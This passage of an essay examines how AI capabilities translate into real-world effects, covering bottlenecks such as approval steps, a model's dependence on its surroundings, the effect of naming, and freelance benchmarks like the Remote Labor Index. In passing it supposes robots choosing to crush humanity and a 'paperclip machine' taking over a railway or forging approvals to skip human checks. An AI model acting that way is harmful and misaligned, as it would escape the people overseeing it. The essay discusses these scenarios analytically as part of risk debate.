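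A reader of LessWrong, an online forum, asked Rao a similar question about hypothetical robots that researchers had trained, which could make plans, change any that failed and invent new technology. The reader asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build such robots, that they definitely wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that they couldn't do it if they tried. The reader disagreed with all three claims. The only word in them that sounds like a human trait is "want", and we could replace it with a claim about which actions the robots would choose.

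### From ability to effects

A machine's abilities may take years to have much effect outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), where they object to treating AI as though it were a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities.

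Simple arithmetic shows why the slow parts of a process matter so much. Suppose a company takes nine months to design a product and one month to get it approved. If AI made the design a hundred times faster, the whole process would take

9 ÷ 100 + 1 = 1.09 months

which is only about nine times faster than before. Making the design a million times faster would barely help, because the approval would still take a month. Thorstad uses the same reasoning against an intelligence explosion, since a single slow step in designing better AI would hold up the rest.

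The protection this gives depends on whether the machine has to wait. The paperclip machine can't legally take over a railway until the seller's lawyers have finished. But a computer virus spreads without anyone's approval, and a machine that could forge approval wouldn't have to wait for it either. Kapoor and colleagues also want institutions to reform, and they consider society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They treat alignment, the effort to give AI systems acceptable aims, as only one of many defences.

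Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is compatible with the view that a machine's power doesn't depend on what we call it. But it shows that this power depends on the machine's surroundings. They give the extreme example of a server running a language model that is left in the desert without electricity. It can do nothing there, though the program is unchanged. A person at the bottom of the sea is in a similar position. So a list of what a machine can do should also include what it is connected to and who will do as it asks.

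Names can affect those surroundings. Bender describes "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term from the beginning, coined in a grant proposal by researchers who needed a label that would appeal to their funders. If investors put more money into a program because its makers call it intelligent, or a manager lets it sign contracts for the same reason, the program can do more than it could before, much as a banknote buys things only because people accept it as money. This effect depends on people's beliefs and can also work in the other direction, since the paperclip machine might get more done if its inspectors thought it was stupid.

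### Counting finished jobs

Researchers can measure some of what machines achieve without deciding whether the machines are intelligent. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that people had been paid to do and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at first scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's announcement of November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

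Even a sceptic who says that no AI agent is truly intelligent has no reason to dispute these scores, which matter to freelancers who compete with the agents. The index is better evidence about paid work than an IQ score would be, because it tests agents on samples of that work. Using it to forecast performance on other work still requires an assumption about which abilities go together. An agent's success on these projects may be good evidence that it can complete similar freelance projects, but much weaker evidence that it could run a factory or manage a difficult employee.

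The index depends on people, who decide which projects to include and judge each result. A project counts once whether it took a professional an afternoon or a month. The professional's work sets the standard, so a result slightly better than his counts the same as one ten times better.

Unlike Turing's judges, these judges compare two pieces of work and don't have to decide whether the worker is human or whether it thinks. Sometimes they can be corrected. If a judge approves a spreadsheet with a mistake in its formulas, anyone who checks the sums can show that she was wrong. The quality of an advertising tune, however, may depend largely on whether people like it. The agent's ability to write such tunes would then depend on how people respond to the tunes, which a listener may like even if she thinks no machine could be intelligent.
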